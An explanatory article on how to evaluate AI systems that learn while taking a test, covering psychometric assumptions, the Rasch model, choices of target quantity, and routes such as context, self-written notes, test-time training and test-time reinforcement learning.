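# Evaluating AI systems that learn from a test while taking it

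## Why a test score assumes a test-taker that does not change

To test an AI system, an evaluator usually gives it a set of questions or tasks (called *items* in testing), marks each answer and reports the share that were right. Developers use these scores to compare models, and safety teams use them to judge whether a system can do something dangerous. Much of the theory behind this practice comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities and traits with tests. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compare AI evaluation with psychometrics and find that both assume the test-taker's ability stays fixed during the test.

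Many AI systems no longer fit that premise. A chatbot's answer can depend on anything earlier in the conversation. An agent, a system that acts through tools over many steps, may write notes to a file and read them later. Some research systems update their own parameters as they work. A *test-time learner* is a system whose later answers in a test can depend on what it encountered earlier in that test. *Within-test learning* is any change in performance caused by earlier items, their feedback or the system's own earlier answers. A test-time learner's score therefore reflects both its *starting ability*, which is how well it performs before it has seen any test items, and its within-test learning.

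### From an average to an ability

Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 items right. The score describes the result of that one test without further assumptions. But anyone who treats it as a measure of skill is making a claim about items the system never saw, and that claim assumes the 100 items represent a wider population of tasks.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues for explicit statistical models of benchmark results. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one average without saying which they mean. Generalized accuracy has wider error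 bars because a different draw of questions would have given a different average, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Chance also affects the score through the test-taker. A system whose answers are partly random would not get the same 70 items right on every run, and its total might not be 70. Psychometricians handle this by imagining that the measurement is repeated many times. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe an observed score as one draw from the distribution of scores a person would get over those repetitions. The *true score* is the average of that distribution, and measurement error is the difference between the observed score and the true score. They stress that no definition of a repetition is universally correct. The investigator decides whether items, occasions or raters vary,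 and the true score depends on that decision.

Repeating a test on the same person is awkward because people remember, learn and tire. In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld avoided this problem with a thought experiment in which someone asks a Mr. Brown over and over whether he favors the United Nations, and washes his brain after each answer. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick used the thought experiment in their 1968 account of classical test theory, the framework that the concept of a true score comes from.

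The imagined brainwashing can actually be carried out on software. An evaluator who saves the system before the test can restore it and run the test again. The evaluator can also repeat the test without restoring the system. If the system learns, these two kinds of repetition can have different average scores, and therefore different true scores. They are equivalent for a test-taker that does not change, which is why evaluators ordinarily don't need to say which one they mean.

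### The Rasch model and local independence

Classical theory works mainly with whole scores. Item response theory works one item at a time, and its simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If θ is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.72.

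If the model fits, the estimate of θ does not depend on which items the evaluator picked. AI researchers already use this property. Truong and colleagues re-estimate θ after every answer, then choose the item whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. Across 22 benchmarks and 172 language models, this procedure recovered accuracy on the full benchmark to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the items. But the formula has a single θ for the whole test, so it assumes that θ does not change as the test proceeds.

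To estimate a test-taker's ability, θ, from a string of answers, software multiplies together the probabilities of the separate answers. This is valid only under *local independence*. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* gives the usual definition, which is that at a given level of ability, the response to one item does not affect the probability of a response to another. Answers may still correlate across people, since able people do well on most items, but local independence assumes that ability accounts for all of that correlation.

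Local independence fails when slow examinees never reach the last items of a timed test, or when several items draw on the same vocabulary. It also fails when the test-taker learns during the test. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* describes how the test-taker picks up knowledge from the questions, so that θ rises before the test is over. Fixed ability and local independence then fail together, and a model that assumes both can give biased estimates of ability.

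Local independence seems to hold fairly well on ordinary AI benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports values of Yen's Q3, a statistic that measures how strongly the answers to two items still correlate after accounting for ability. The average was close to zero on every benchmark, and on ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice benchmarks, only around 1% of item pairs exceeded the 0.20 threshold, probably because of shared templates and overlapping topics.

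A Q3 near zero does not rule out learning during the test. If every system met the items in the same order and gained about the same amount from each, the later items would look easier than they are. The fitted model would absorb the gain into the item difficulties, b, and Q3 would stay near zero.

### What a system carries from one item to the next

Whether a fixed θ is a reasonable assumption depends on the system's *state*, meaning everything it carries from one item to the next, whether context, stored notes, files or changed weights (the numerical parameters learned in training). *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by where their adaptation takes place. The paper defines a session as everything that happens within a single context window, the stretch of text a model can take into account at once.

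| Kind of system | What changes as it works | What survives the end of a session |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; each query is independent | Nothing new |
| Learning in context | The text in the context window | Nothing new |
| Learning through a store | Notes, files or memories outside the model | The store; the weights stay as they were |
| Learning through changed parameters | The weights, or the agent's own architecture | The changed parameters |

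Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's output for an input x as drawn from a distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's state. In a frozen system, z stays fixed, so the same question has the same distribution of answers at item 1 and at item 100. If z changes during the test, that distribution can change too. Performance can also get worse, and they point to language models that lose accuracy as their context grows long and to safety behavior that erodes over a conversation.

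"Frozen" in this scheme describes the whole system, so a system with fixed weights is not necessarily frozen. A plain language model with no memory feature is frozen for the purposes of the test if the evaluator opens a new context window for every item, but it learns in context if the evaluator runs all the items in one conversation. The test procedure can therefore determine which row of the table a system belongs in.

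A fresh context window does not, however, erase notes that an agent keeps in a file, and wiping the file does not undo changes to the model's weights. A single system can also combine several of these mechanisms. Developers may share a memory store or a weight update across users, in which case what one copy of a system encounters during a test could affect another copy's answers.

Context and memory features are widely used, while changing a model's weights after release is still mostly a research topic. Evaluation before release still assumes that the system will not change, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to track a system's behavior over its whole trajectory rather than at one point.

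### A worked example

Suppose a system takes a test of 100 equally difficult items and starts with a 40% chance of getting any one of them right. In Rasch terms, θ − b begins at ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405. Suppose also that each item adds 0.01 to θ, whether or not the system answers it correctly. Each addition raises the chance of success by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but after 100 items θ − b has risen by a full unit to 0.595, and the chance of success is about 64%. The average chance over the 100 items is about 52%, which is the score the evaluator should expect to report.

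The system would get about 40% of such items right before the test and about 64% after it, so the 52% score does not describe its ability at either time. Its chance of a correct answer was 52% only briefly, around item 50. The usual error bar does not cover the change either. For a score of 52% on 100 items, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 62% and excludes both the starting and the final ability.

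This learner's expected score depends on the length of the test, which it should not. The score is about 46% on a 50-item test and about 63% on a 200-item test, even though the system starts from the same place. For a fixed test-taker, extra items only narrow the uncertainty around the same expected score. On the 100-item test, a frozen system with a steady 52% chance on every item would, on average, get the same score as the learner, and a reader could not tell from the two averages that one system had improved by 24 points and the other had not changed.

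The constant step is a simplification. A real system might learn quickly and then level off, learn only when it gets feedback, or get worse. Psychometricians have models with a learning term that let θ change from item to item.

### Contamination and longer thinking

Within-test learning is easy to confuse with *training-data contamination*, in which test items appear in the data a model was trained on before the test. Truong and colleagues compare contamination to teaching to the test, because exposure to the content inflates measured performance. To prevent contamination, the evaluation program that NIST announced in July 2026 keeps its test items in sequestered datasets that model developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

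Secrecy of that kind would not have changed the worked example. The system had never seen the items before the test, and its advantage grew as it learned from them while answering. Secrecy cannot prevent this, because the system has to see the items to answer them. A contaminated system has an advantage on the leaked items from the first one onward, even if it is frozen. Restoring the system's saved state after every item would stop it from learning during the test but would not remove contamination, which is in the saved weights.

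However, the first effect can produce something very like the second. If an agent keeps its notes from one sitting and the evaluator reuses the same items, the agent begins the next sitting with test content already in those notes.

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and more room for reasoning can raise the score. A system that discards this reasoning before the next item still counts as frozen by the definition that Pacchiardi and colleagues use. In Rasch terms, θ may be higher, but it stays constant throughout the test. The allowance for reasoning is then a test condition, like the time limit in a school exam. If the reasoning stays in the context window, however, the work done on item 7 is available for item 8, and the system can learn during the test.

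The boundary is harder to draw for agents, which may run code, read the error message and try again dozens of times before submitting a result. Truong and colleagues treat a multi-step task as one item when it has a clear criterion of success at the end, such as whether the agent has resolved a software issue. On that reading, whatever the agent finds out between its first attempt and its final answer is part of solving the item. It counts as within-test learning only if it affects how the agent handles a later task.

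## Choosing which ability the score should report

A system that starts a test at 40% and finishes at 64% has no single ability to report, so the evaluator has to pick one. There are at least four to pick from. Let a(k) be the chance that the system, after working through k items, gets a new item of the same kind right. (This is an average, both over the items it might meet next and over the ways the first k might have gone.) For a test of n items, the four quantities are:

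| Quantity | Definition | A learner | A frozen system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ability | a(0) | 40% | 60% |
| Test average | [a(0) + a(1) + … + a(n−1)] / n | 52% | 60% |
| Ability after learning | a(n) | 64% | 60% |
| Learning speed | [a(n) − a(0)] / n | 0.24 points per item | 0 |

The learner is the one from the worked example, with n = 100. The frozen system gets 60% of such items right throughout. Which system is better depends on the row and can also depend on the length of the test, since over 200 items the learner would lead on the test average too.

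In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) say a *rank reversal* occurs when an evaluation ranks the worse of two models higher. A buyer who wants the system that will be better after 100 tasks gets a rank reversal here if they choose by the 100-item average, even if that average is perfectly accurate.

What a system learns during a test consists of *transferable gain*, which also helps on unseen items of the same kind, and *item-specific gain*, which helps only if the same items come back. Because a(k) is defined on new items, a(n) − a(0) measures only transferable gain. An evaluator who repeated the original 100 items at the end would get a figure that includes both kinds of gain.

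An ordinary run of the test gives the test average. The other quantities take extra work. To estimate a(0), evaluators can restore the system's saved state before every item (a *reset*). To estimate a(n), they can freeze a copy of the system after n items (a *snapshot*) and test it on new items.

### Matching the quantity to the decision

People use rankings to choose a model, and the right ranking depends on how they will run it. Someone who will clear the system's memory between tasks should compare starting abilities, while someone who will leave it working on one firm's problems for a year should care far more about ability after learning. The test average suits the narrower case of a batch of work about as long as the test. If a firm uses the learner above to process 100 forms and then deletes it, the firm should expect 52 correct forms.

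Approving a release is harder, because the system that the approver tested may not be the one that people use a few months later. Regulators of medical AI have traditionally avoided this by requiring "locked" models, which do not change with use. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, all at the US Food and Drug Administration, look at devices that developers update in separate steps. The test data change between steps as well, to keep up with the patient population and to stop developers from overfitting to one dataset. A rise in the score from 0.6 to 0.8 could then come from a better model or from easier cases. Running the old model on the new data separates the two:

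learning = S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data)

potential = S(old model, old data) − S(old model, new data)

Here S is the score, and potential measures how much harder the new data are for the old model. Learning minus potential equals the raw change in the score. If the old model also gets 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero, potential is −0.2, and the whole improvement came from the data. In a simulation with chest X-rays from three successive populations, Burgon and colleagues found that the model's best score came at the step with the lowest potential, and they attributed this score more to an easier population than to a better model. They also measure retention, the new model's average score on earlier datasets, weighting recent ones more heavily, because patients like the earlier ones may still appear.

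When a system learns in separate steps, a regulator can test it again after each one. A system that learns continuously has no such points, so the regulator needs to know a(k) for every amount of experience the approval covers. The lowest of those values matters most for an ability that users depend on, such as spotting a tumor, and the highest matters most for an ability that could do harm.

Forecasting months of use requires values of a(k) far beyond the end of the test, and learning speed alone predicts them poorly. At 0.24 points per item, a straight line from 40% passes 100% after about 250 items. Truong and colleagues list several rules by which ability might grow, including one with a fixed step size and one whose steps shrink as evidence accumulates. Both could fit the same short test but give very different forecasts for the third month. Measuring ability at more points along the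 way helps. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing a capability before the system acquires it, right afterward, and again after a later update, and treats this as stronger evidence than a long run with one score at the end.

### Contaminant or part of the ability

Evaluators disagree about whether learning during a test should count. Education has long used two kinds of test. *Summative assessment* comes at the end of a course and certifies what a student has learned. It offers no feedback and treats ability as fixed. *Formative assessment* takes place during a course so that teachers can adapt their teaching, and it may itself change the student's ability. Truong and colleagues compare summative assessment to a benchmark that ranks models once, and formative assessment to an evaluation that supplies examples or feedback to see how a model adapts.

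One argument for treating within-test learning as a contaminant is that it makes the score depend on the test's length, item order and feedback, which are not properties of the system. It also makes a good score hard to explain, because the system may have had a stronger base model or been a better learner. To separate the two, *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) admits only tasks on which every system starts well below the maximum score and has something to learn that general training would not have supplied.

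However, if a product remembers what it has done, a test that wipes its memory before every item doesn't measure the product people will use. Truong and colleagues allow for this in open-ended interactive settings, where change within a session may be what the test should measure rather than a confound to remove.

Three deployments show when each argument applies. Suppose first that a company runs a coding agent in a fresh environment for every ticket and deletes everything afterward, so what the agent learns on one ticket cannot help with the next. If the evaluator ran all the test items in one conversation, the score includes a gain that no customer will receive. The contaminant view is right in this case, and the company needs a(0).

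If the agent keeps a separate memory for each user, every user starts with a system at a(0) and moves along the curve at their own pace. Someone who brings five tasks a year stays close to a(0), while a daily user soon moves away from it. A single ability score has to average over users, and the average depends on how many tasks they bring. Item-specific gain can also count, because a user who asks for the same monthly report benefits when the agent remembers how it built the last one, even if that memory helps with nothing else.

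When all users share one memory, a measurement of the system's starting ability goes out of date quickly. If 1,000 users bring 20 tasks each per day, the system gains as much experience in one day as a private copy with one of those users would gain in 1,000 days. By the time a new user arrives, thousands of other people's tasks have already changed the system, for better or worse. The evaluator of such a system mostly needs to know about the learning, and a score that excludes all of it describes the system only in the first few minutes after launch.

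The score should include a gain from learning during the test only if the system will get the same kind of experience in use, so neither side is right about all tests. Sometimes only part of a system's gain should count. If the evaluator reveals the correct answer after every item and users never do, some of the improvement comes from feedback the system won't get in use.

### Dynamic testing of children

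Psychologists who want to know how well a child can learn use *dynamic testing*, which puts teaching inside the test, usually as a training phase between a pretest and a posttest. *Puzzling with potential* (Stevenson, 2012) contrasts dynamic tests, which measure how much the child benefits from feedback, with conventional "static" tests, which often treat feedback as a source of error.

Stevenson studied analogical reasoning in 252 Dutch schoolchildren aged five to nine. Each problem was a two-by-two grid of animals with one square empty. The child worked out how the animals changed across the grid (in color, size or number, for example) and dragged the right ones into the empty square. The children took a 20-item pretest without help, had two training sessions with ten other items, and then took a posttest that used the same transformations with different animals and colors. Stevenson randomly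 assigned the children to one of two kinds of training. One group got graduated prompts, which were up to five hints that began with general advice and ended with step-by-step help. The other group was told only whether each attempt was right or wrong.

A child of average ability went from a 6% to a 33% chance of solving an average item. Prompts multiplied the odds of success by about 14, and plain feedback multiplied them by about 7. Children differed widely in how much they gained, and those with lower pretest scores tended to gain more (a correlation of about −0.5). Mathematics achievement was related to both the pretest score and the gain, while age and working memory were related only to the pretest score.

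The gain therefore contains information that the pretest lacks, which is the main reason to measure it. But every child in the study received some training, so the overall rise in scores reflects both teaching and taking a similar test twice. The difference between the two randomly assigned groups is better evidence that the hints themselves helped. The mathematics results came from earlier school assessments, so they do not show that the gain predicts later achievement.

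Subtracting the pretest score from the posttest score is a bad way to measure such gains. Differences between two noisy scores are often unreliable, and a child who was unlucky on the pretest will seem to have improved. A percentage point also represents different amounts of ability at different score levels. In the Rasch model, a rise in ability that increases one child's chance of answering an item correctly from 50% to 60% would increase another child's from 90% to only about 93%. Stevenson therefore measured change on the Rasch scale, after checking that the relative difficulties of the items were nearly the same on the pretest and posttest (correlation 0.97).

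For AI evaluation, the difference between prompts and feedback matters as much as the gain. Neither figure is a definitive measure of these children's learning ability, because each depends on the teaching they got. The choice of training tasks matters too. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, pairs five training tasks with five held-out ones in each group. It warns that a gain may only be the reuse of a template if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires, and that the lack of a gain doesn't show whether the agent can learn if the training tasks are unrelated to the test.

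### Unequal preparation before the test

Even a(0) can mislead, because it depends on how well the developer prepared the system for this kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the phrase *training on the test task* for any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. An example is adding question-and-answer data in the test's format. Unlike contamination, this requires no leaked items, and they do not regard it as cheating.

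Researchers compared 56 base models, which have not been tuned for instructions or chat, and grouped them by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained all the models further on the same task-relevant data, with roughly 100,000 examples for multiple choice and 600,000 for mathematics. Both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the extra training, as would be expected if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

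A second experiment is evidence against memorized test questions as the cause of the original gap. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage under the usual scoring, which uses the probability a model assigns to each possible completion. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Only the format had changed, so the advantage lay in handling it. The researchers also gave only some of the older models extra task training. This produced a gap much like the one between old and new models, and giving every model the same training removed it.

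Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

### Train-before-test and what it hides

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this remedy into a general method. They took 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, and trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, which made 1,464 trained copies. Each copy then took the test for the benchmark it had trained on. They call the result a model's *potential*, in contrast to its performance as released. (This potential has nothing to do with the FDA group's measure.)

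They mainly measured how well two benchmarks agree on the order of the models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Average tau rose from 0.52 before the common training to 0.76 afterward. This means that, on average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% afterward. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor also accounted for more of the variation between models, up from 70% to 86%.

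This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. The size of the effect on other benchmarks is less certain, because the researchers left out six on which the training behaved oddly, for example by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. Preparation mostly works on the remaining 24. The method also needs training data, which many benchmarks no longer supply, and permission to train the model, which some commercial providers do not readily give.

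Equal preparation hides several differences that a user may care about, most obviously starting ability. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than Pythia models with similar training compute, and afterward the two families followed much the same trend. A developer who plans to retrain either one can treat them as comparable, but someone who uses them as released will find Qwen 1.5 much better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede this: "What's an unfair advantage for some may be the feature of others." Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting potential in addition to ordinary scores.

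Training every model on the same large number of examples also hides differences in learning speed. If one model needs 500 examples to reach its final level and another needs 50,000, their scores won't show that difference. And since each copy took only the test it had trained for, the scores don't show whether it lost ability on other tasks.

Finally, potential is not the same as a(n) for an agent in use. Training on thousands of labeled examples changes a model's weights, while most deployed agents learn from notes, files and earlier conversation. A model could respond well to training but make poor use of that material. Train-before-test is closest to dynamic testing that reports only the posttest, which Stevenson says psychologists often do because raw gains are so unreliable.

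### Writing the target down before the test

Clinical researchers call the exact quantity a trial is meant to estimate the *estimand*, and they have guidelines for defining it. Binette and Reiter adapt these guidelines to AI. An evaluator first specifies the population of cases, how to obtain and handle the data, what to measure on each case and how to combine the measurements, then chooses a statistical method. For a system that learns, the evaluator also has to specify what the system learns from. *DelegateEval* (2026), a paper on agents that handle outside services for a person, proposes that evaluators fix in advance the agent's version before any update, the experience the agent may reuse, the update budget, the main metrics and a set of independent test tasks.

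Put together, these suggest a short procedure:

1. Name the decision and the deployment. Write down what the system will carry from one task to the next, and whether users share it.
2. Identify the exact version and saved state that count as the start.
3. Describe the permitted experience, including the number and kind of tasks, the feedback and any limit on computation or human help. Match it to what the system will get in use.
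4. Choose a(0), the test average, a(n) or learning speed, and give a value for n. State whether the target is benchmark accuracy or, as in the definition of a(k), generalized accuracy, a choice that NIST advises evaluators to make explicit.
5. Choose the scale (percentage points or log odds) and the weights for averaging over items and users. Decide how to treat failed runs.
6. Commit to reporting zero and negative gains. If test data leak or the versions cannot be matched, *DelegateEval* advises saying that the cause of a change is unknown and not that the agent learned.

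For a support agent with a separate memory for each customer, the written target might read, "We want to estimate the chance that version 3, after starting with an empty memory and handling 200 tickets from one customer, resolves a new ticket from that customer. The agent receives the customer's ordinary corrections but no answer key. We average over customers, counting each one equally."

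## Finding the ways a system can learn during a test

A written target states what a system may learn from. The evaluator must then check that the test setup allows only that experience, by auditing every route through which information from an earlier item, or from outside the test, could affect a later answer. For each route, the evaluator needs to know what information enters, where it stays and how to detect it.

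This information varies in how much it helps a system, and some of it reveals the answers. The text of a question shows the format, subject and vocabulary of the test. A correct answer helps most if the same item comes back, but it can also teach a method that works on new items. Right-or-wrong feedback can reveal the correct answer too, since a system that may keep trying a four-option question knows the answer after at most three wrong attempts. Even a total score can reveal answers, because someone who resubmits with one answer changed can see whether the total went up, so evaluators need to limit how many scores they release. A system can also learn from its own earlier answers, which may contain a useful method even if nobody marks them.

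### Earlier items left in the context

The simplest way for a system to learn during a test is through a conversation that continues from one item to the next. The questions, the system's answers, and any feedback from the evaluator stay in the context window until the session ends. The evaluator can detect this by logging the full input for a late item and searching it for text from earlier ones. The log should record what reaches the model, because some software automatically adds earlier turns or a summary of them.

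Context left over from earlier items does not always help. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models that are now old, on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. With no history, each model solved 11. With the same instructions and every earlier problem and answer in the context, Claude solved 8 and GPT-4o solved 4 (the paper's text gives a lower figure for GPT-4o, equivalent to 2). On 30 problems from the 2025 competition, Claude fell from 7 to 2 and GPT-4o from 3 to 1. These samples are small, but scores fell in all four comparisons. An evaluator who runs all the items in one conversation may therefore report a score below the system's starting ability.

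### Notes the system writes for itself

The Dynamic Cheatsheet method replaces the full history with notes. The model answers each item with its current notes in the context. Then, in response to a second prompt, the same model revises the notes using the item and its answer, for use on the next item. Nobody tells the model whether its answer was right. Another version also looks up the three most similar earlier questions, with the model's answers to them, and revises the notes before answering.

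The largest gain came on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with fuller instructions but empty notes, and 99% with notes. Early in the sequence it wrote a short program that tries every combination, and the program stayed in the notes for the remaining puzzles. The right baseline for the effect of the notes is 19%, because the rise from 10% to 19% came from the instructions. The choice of baseline matters more on AIME 2024, where Claude solved 7 problems with the plain prompt, 11 with the instructions and 15 with notes, so half of the improvement came from the instructions.

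The 99% came from the version that looks up earlier questions. It revises the notes after seeing the new question but before answering it, so the question's text can enter the notes. But the model had not attempted the question before, and nobody gave it the correct answer. Suzgun and colleagues still measured 93% with the simpler version, which revises the notes only after each answer. The stored program should also work on new Game of 24 puzzles, so the gain should transfer, but only to puzzles of that kind. Claude never settled on such a program, and its score rose only from 10% with empty notes to 14%. GPT-4o's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 51.6% to 44.0% with one version of the notes. A faulty method in the notes can spread to later answers, just as a good one can. A single run with one question order can also show a gain that the notes did not cause.

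If the evaluator can read the store where a system keeps its notes, they can easily audit the notes by comparing the store's contents before and after each test item to see what was added. Before using the test again, the evaluator should also search the store for the wording of test items, because the version that looks up earlier questions keeps them in full.

### Training on a task's own examples

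Some systems change their weights during a test. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues studied *test-time training*, in which a model trains briefly on material from the test before it answers. They tried it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles different from the multiple-choice benchmark also called ARC. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid.

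The method uses each example pair in turn as a practice question, with the remaining pairs as demonstrations. It then flips, rotates and recolors the grids to produce up to 250 practice questions. For each puzzle, it trains a new *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on these questions. The model then answers several transformed versions of the real question, and the method chooses the final answer by vote.

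The model does train on correct answers, but only those printed in the puzzle, which every solver receives. It is scored on a separate answer that stays hidden. On the 400 public validation puzzles, the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, a gain that reflects voting as well as training. Their best result with a single model of that size, 53.0%, came from applying the method to another team's model. That model had already scored 39.3% with its own form of test-time training, so the baseline was another system that learned during the test, not a frozen model. An ensemble with a program-writing system reached 61.9%, compared with 54.4% for the other team's ensemble and 60.2% for the average person.

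The ensemble scored only 47.5% on puzzles that the organizers keep hidden. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles may differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they used 80 of the public puzzles to choose their training settings, which may have raised the public score. If it did, information from total scores entered the system through the researchers' choice of settings, and restoring the model's saved state would not remove it.

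Each puzzle gets a new adapter, so nothing carries over to the next one, and the training is part of solving the puzzle, much like longer reasoning. If all the puzzles share one adapter, learning does carry over. In a trial on 80 ARC puzzles, the system solved seven fewer with a shared adapter than with separate ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly language-based tasks, sharing improved the score because practice on one task helped with similar ones. An evaluator can tell the two designs apart by computing a checksum of all the weights, including adapters, at the start of each task, which stays the same if nothing carries over.

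### Training on the text of the questions

A model can also train on a question that comes with no answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, do this by lowering the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how much a text surprises it. For a question of T tokens (words or pieces of words):

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

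A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Training on geography questions makes geography questions less surprising to the model, and may also make correct answers more likely. For a small training step of size η, the log-probability of the correct answer changes by about η times the inner product of the gradient for the question and the gradient for the answer. If the inner product is positive, a step that makes the question less surprising also makes the correct answer more likely. Hu and colleagues found it positive in 98.75% of 400 batches of question–answer pairs.

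Most answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how much wording they shared with a reference answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on four subjects. In the middle column, the model trained on all the test questions and was then scored on them. In the last column, it worked through the questions in order and updated its weights once every 100 questions.

| Subject | No training | Trained on the whole test | Updated along the way |
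|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

On medicine, almost all of the gain disappeared when the model had to learn while answering. The gain may have been specific to the questions it had trained on, or the model may have given most of its answers before it had learned much. Only new medical questions could separate the two explanations. Some of the gain may also be in style, since the measure rewards shared wording, but the model also improved from 76.1% to 80.7% on school mathematics, where only an exact answer counts.

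The result depends heavily on the training goal. An older method that reduces the model's uncertainty about its own output, instead of its surprise at the question, lowered the geography score from 0.245 to 0.078. In all these cases the information stays in the weights, and the checksum test detects it.

### Taking the majority answer as the label

*Test-time reinforcement learning* uses the model's own most common answer in place of the missing answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, then trained it by rewarding the answers that matched the most common one. The model went through the questions repeatedly, 80 times for AIME 2024.

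Most rewards can be right even when the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, and of 64 attempts, ten give 5, four give 7 and the other 50 are scattered over other numbers. The label is then 5. The ten attempts that give 5 are wrongly rewarded, and the four that give 7 wrongly get nothing. The other 50 correctly get nothing, so 78% of the rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the first labels were right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right.

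For each of three tests, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the questions without the real answer key, then scored it on those same questions. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, both sets of competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, it improved almost as much as it did when trained on the same questions with the real answer key.

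This method doesn't give the model any correct answers, so a search for leaked answers would find nothing. The evaluator should look for changed weights and many requests for the same question, and ask how the developer chose the training settings. Zuo and colleagues show runs on AIME 2024 that failed with a less suitable temperature (which controls how random the answers are) or batch size. A developer who finds good settings by checking scores on the test has used the answer key, even though the model had no access to it.

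The method no longer needs questions with a single correct answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, had a model generate grading criteria for each question and train on the resulting grades. This raised scores by up to about 20 points on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical questions, again on the questions the model had trained on. They also tested the model on separate benchmarks to see whether the gains transferred.

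### Why seeing the questions need not inflate the score

Suppose a model studies 500 movie reviews without seeing the correct labels, then classifies the same reviews as positive or negative. It may learn how people write about movies, but 500 other reviews from the same source would have taught it much the same. If so, its score fairly estimates how well it would do on new reviews after that much study, though it would still overstate the model's ability before studying. The score is too high as an estimate for new reviews only if studying helps more on those particular reviews than on new ones, which would be an item-specific gain.

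*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) measured this difference on 25 text-classification tasks. Dubey trained one copy of a model on the unlabeled test texts, a second on an equal number of other texts from the same source, and a third on neither. All three then learned the task from the same 50 or 100 labeled examples and took the same test. Dubey repeated this with up to 100 random draws per task.

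Training on unlabeled text raised the scores of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, by 2 to 6 points on average, and it hardly mattered whether the text came from the test. Depending on the setup, the copy trained on the test's texts averaged from 0.39 points worse to 0.48 points better than the copy trained on other texts. The average difference was less than 1 point on every task. Mistral 7B, a newer model that was given no labeled examples, showed no inflation either. On one news task, a statistical test for contamination flagged the copy trained on the test's texts, but its score was not detectably inflated. Evidence that a model has been exposed to a test is therefore not enough to show that its score is too high.

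This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and Dubey did not study methods in which a model creates its own labels for the test items. Test-time reinforcement learning does this repeatedly and might strengthen particular answers to particular questions.

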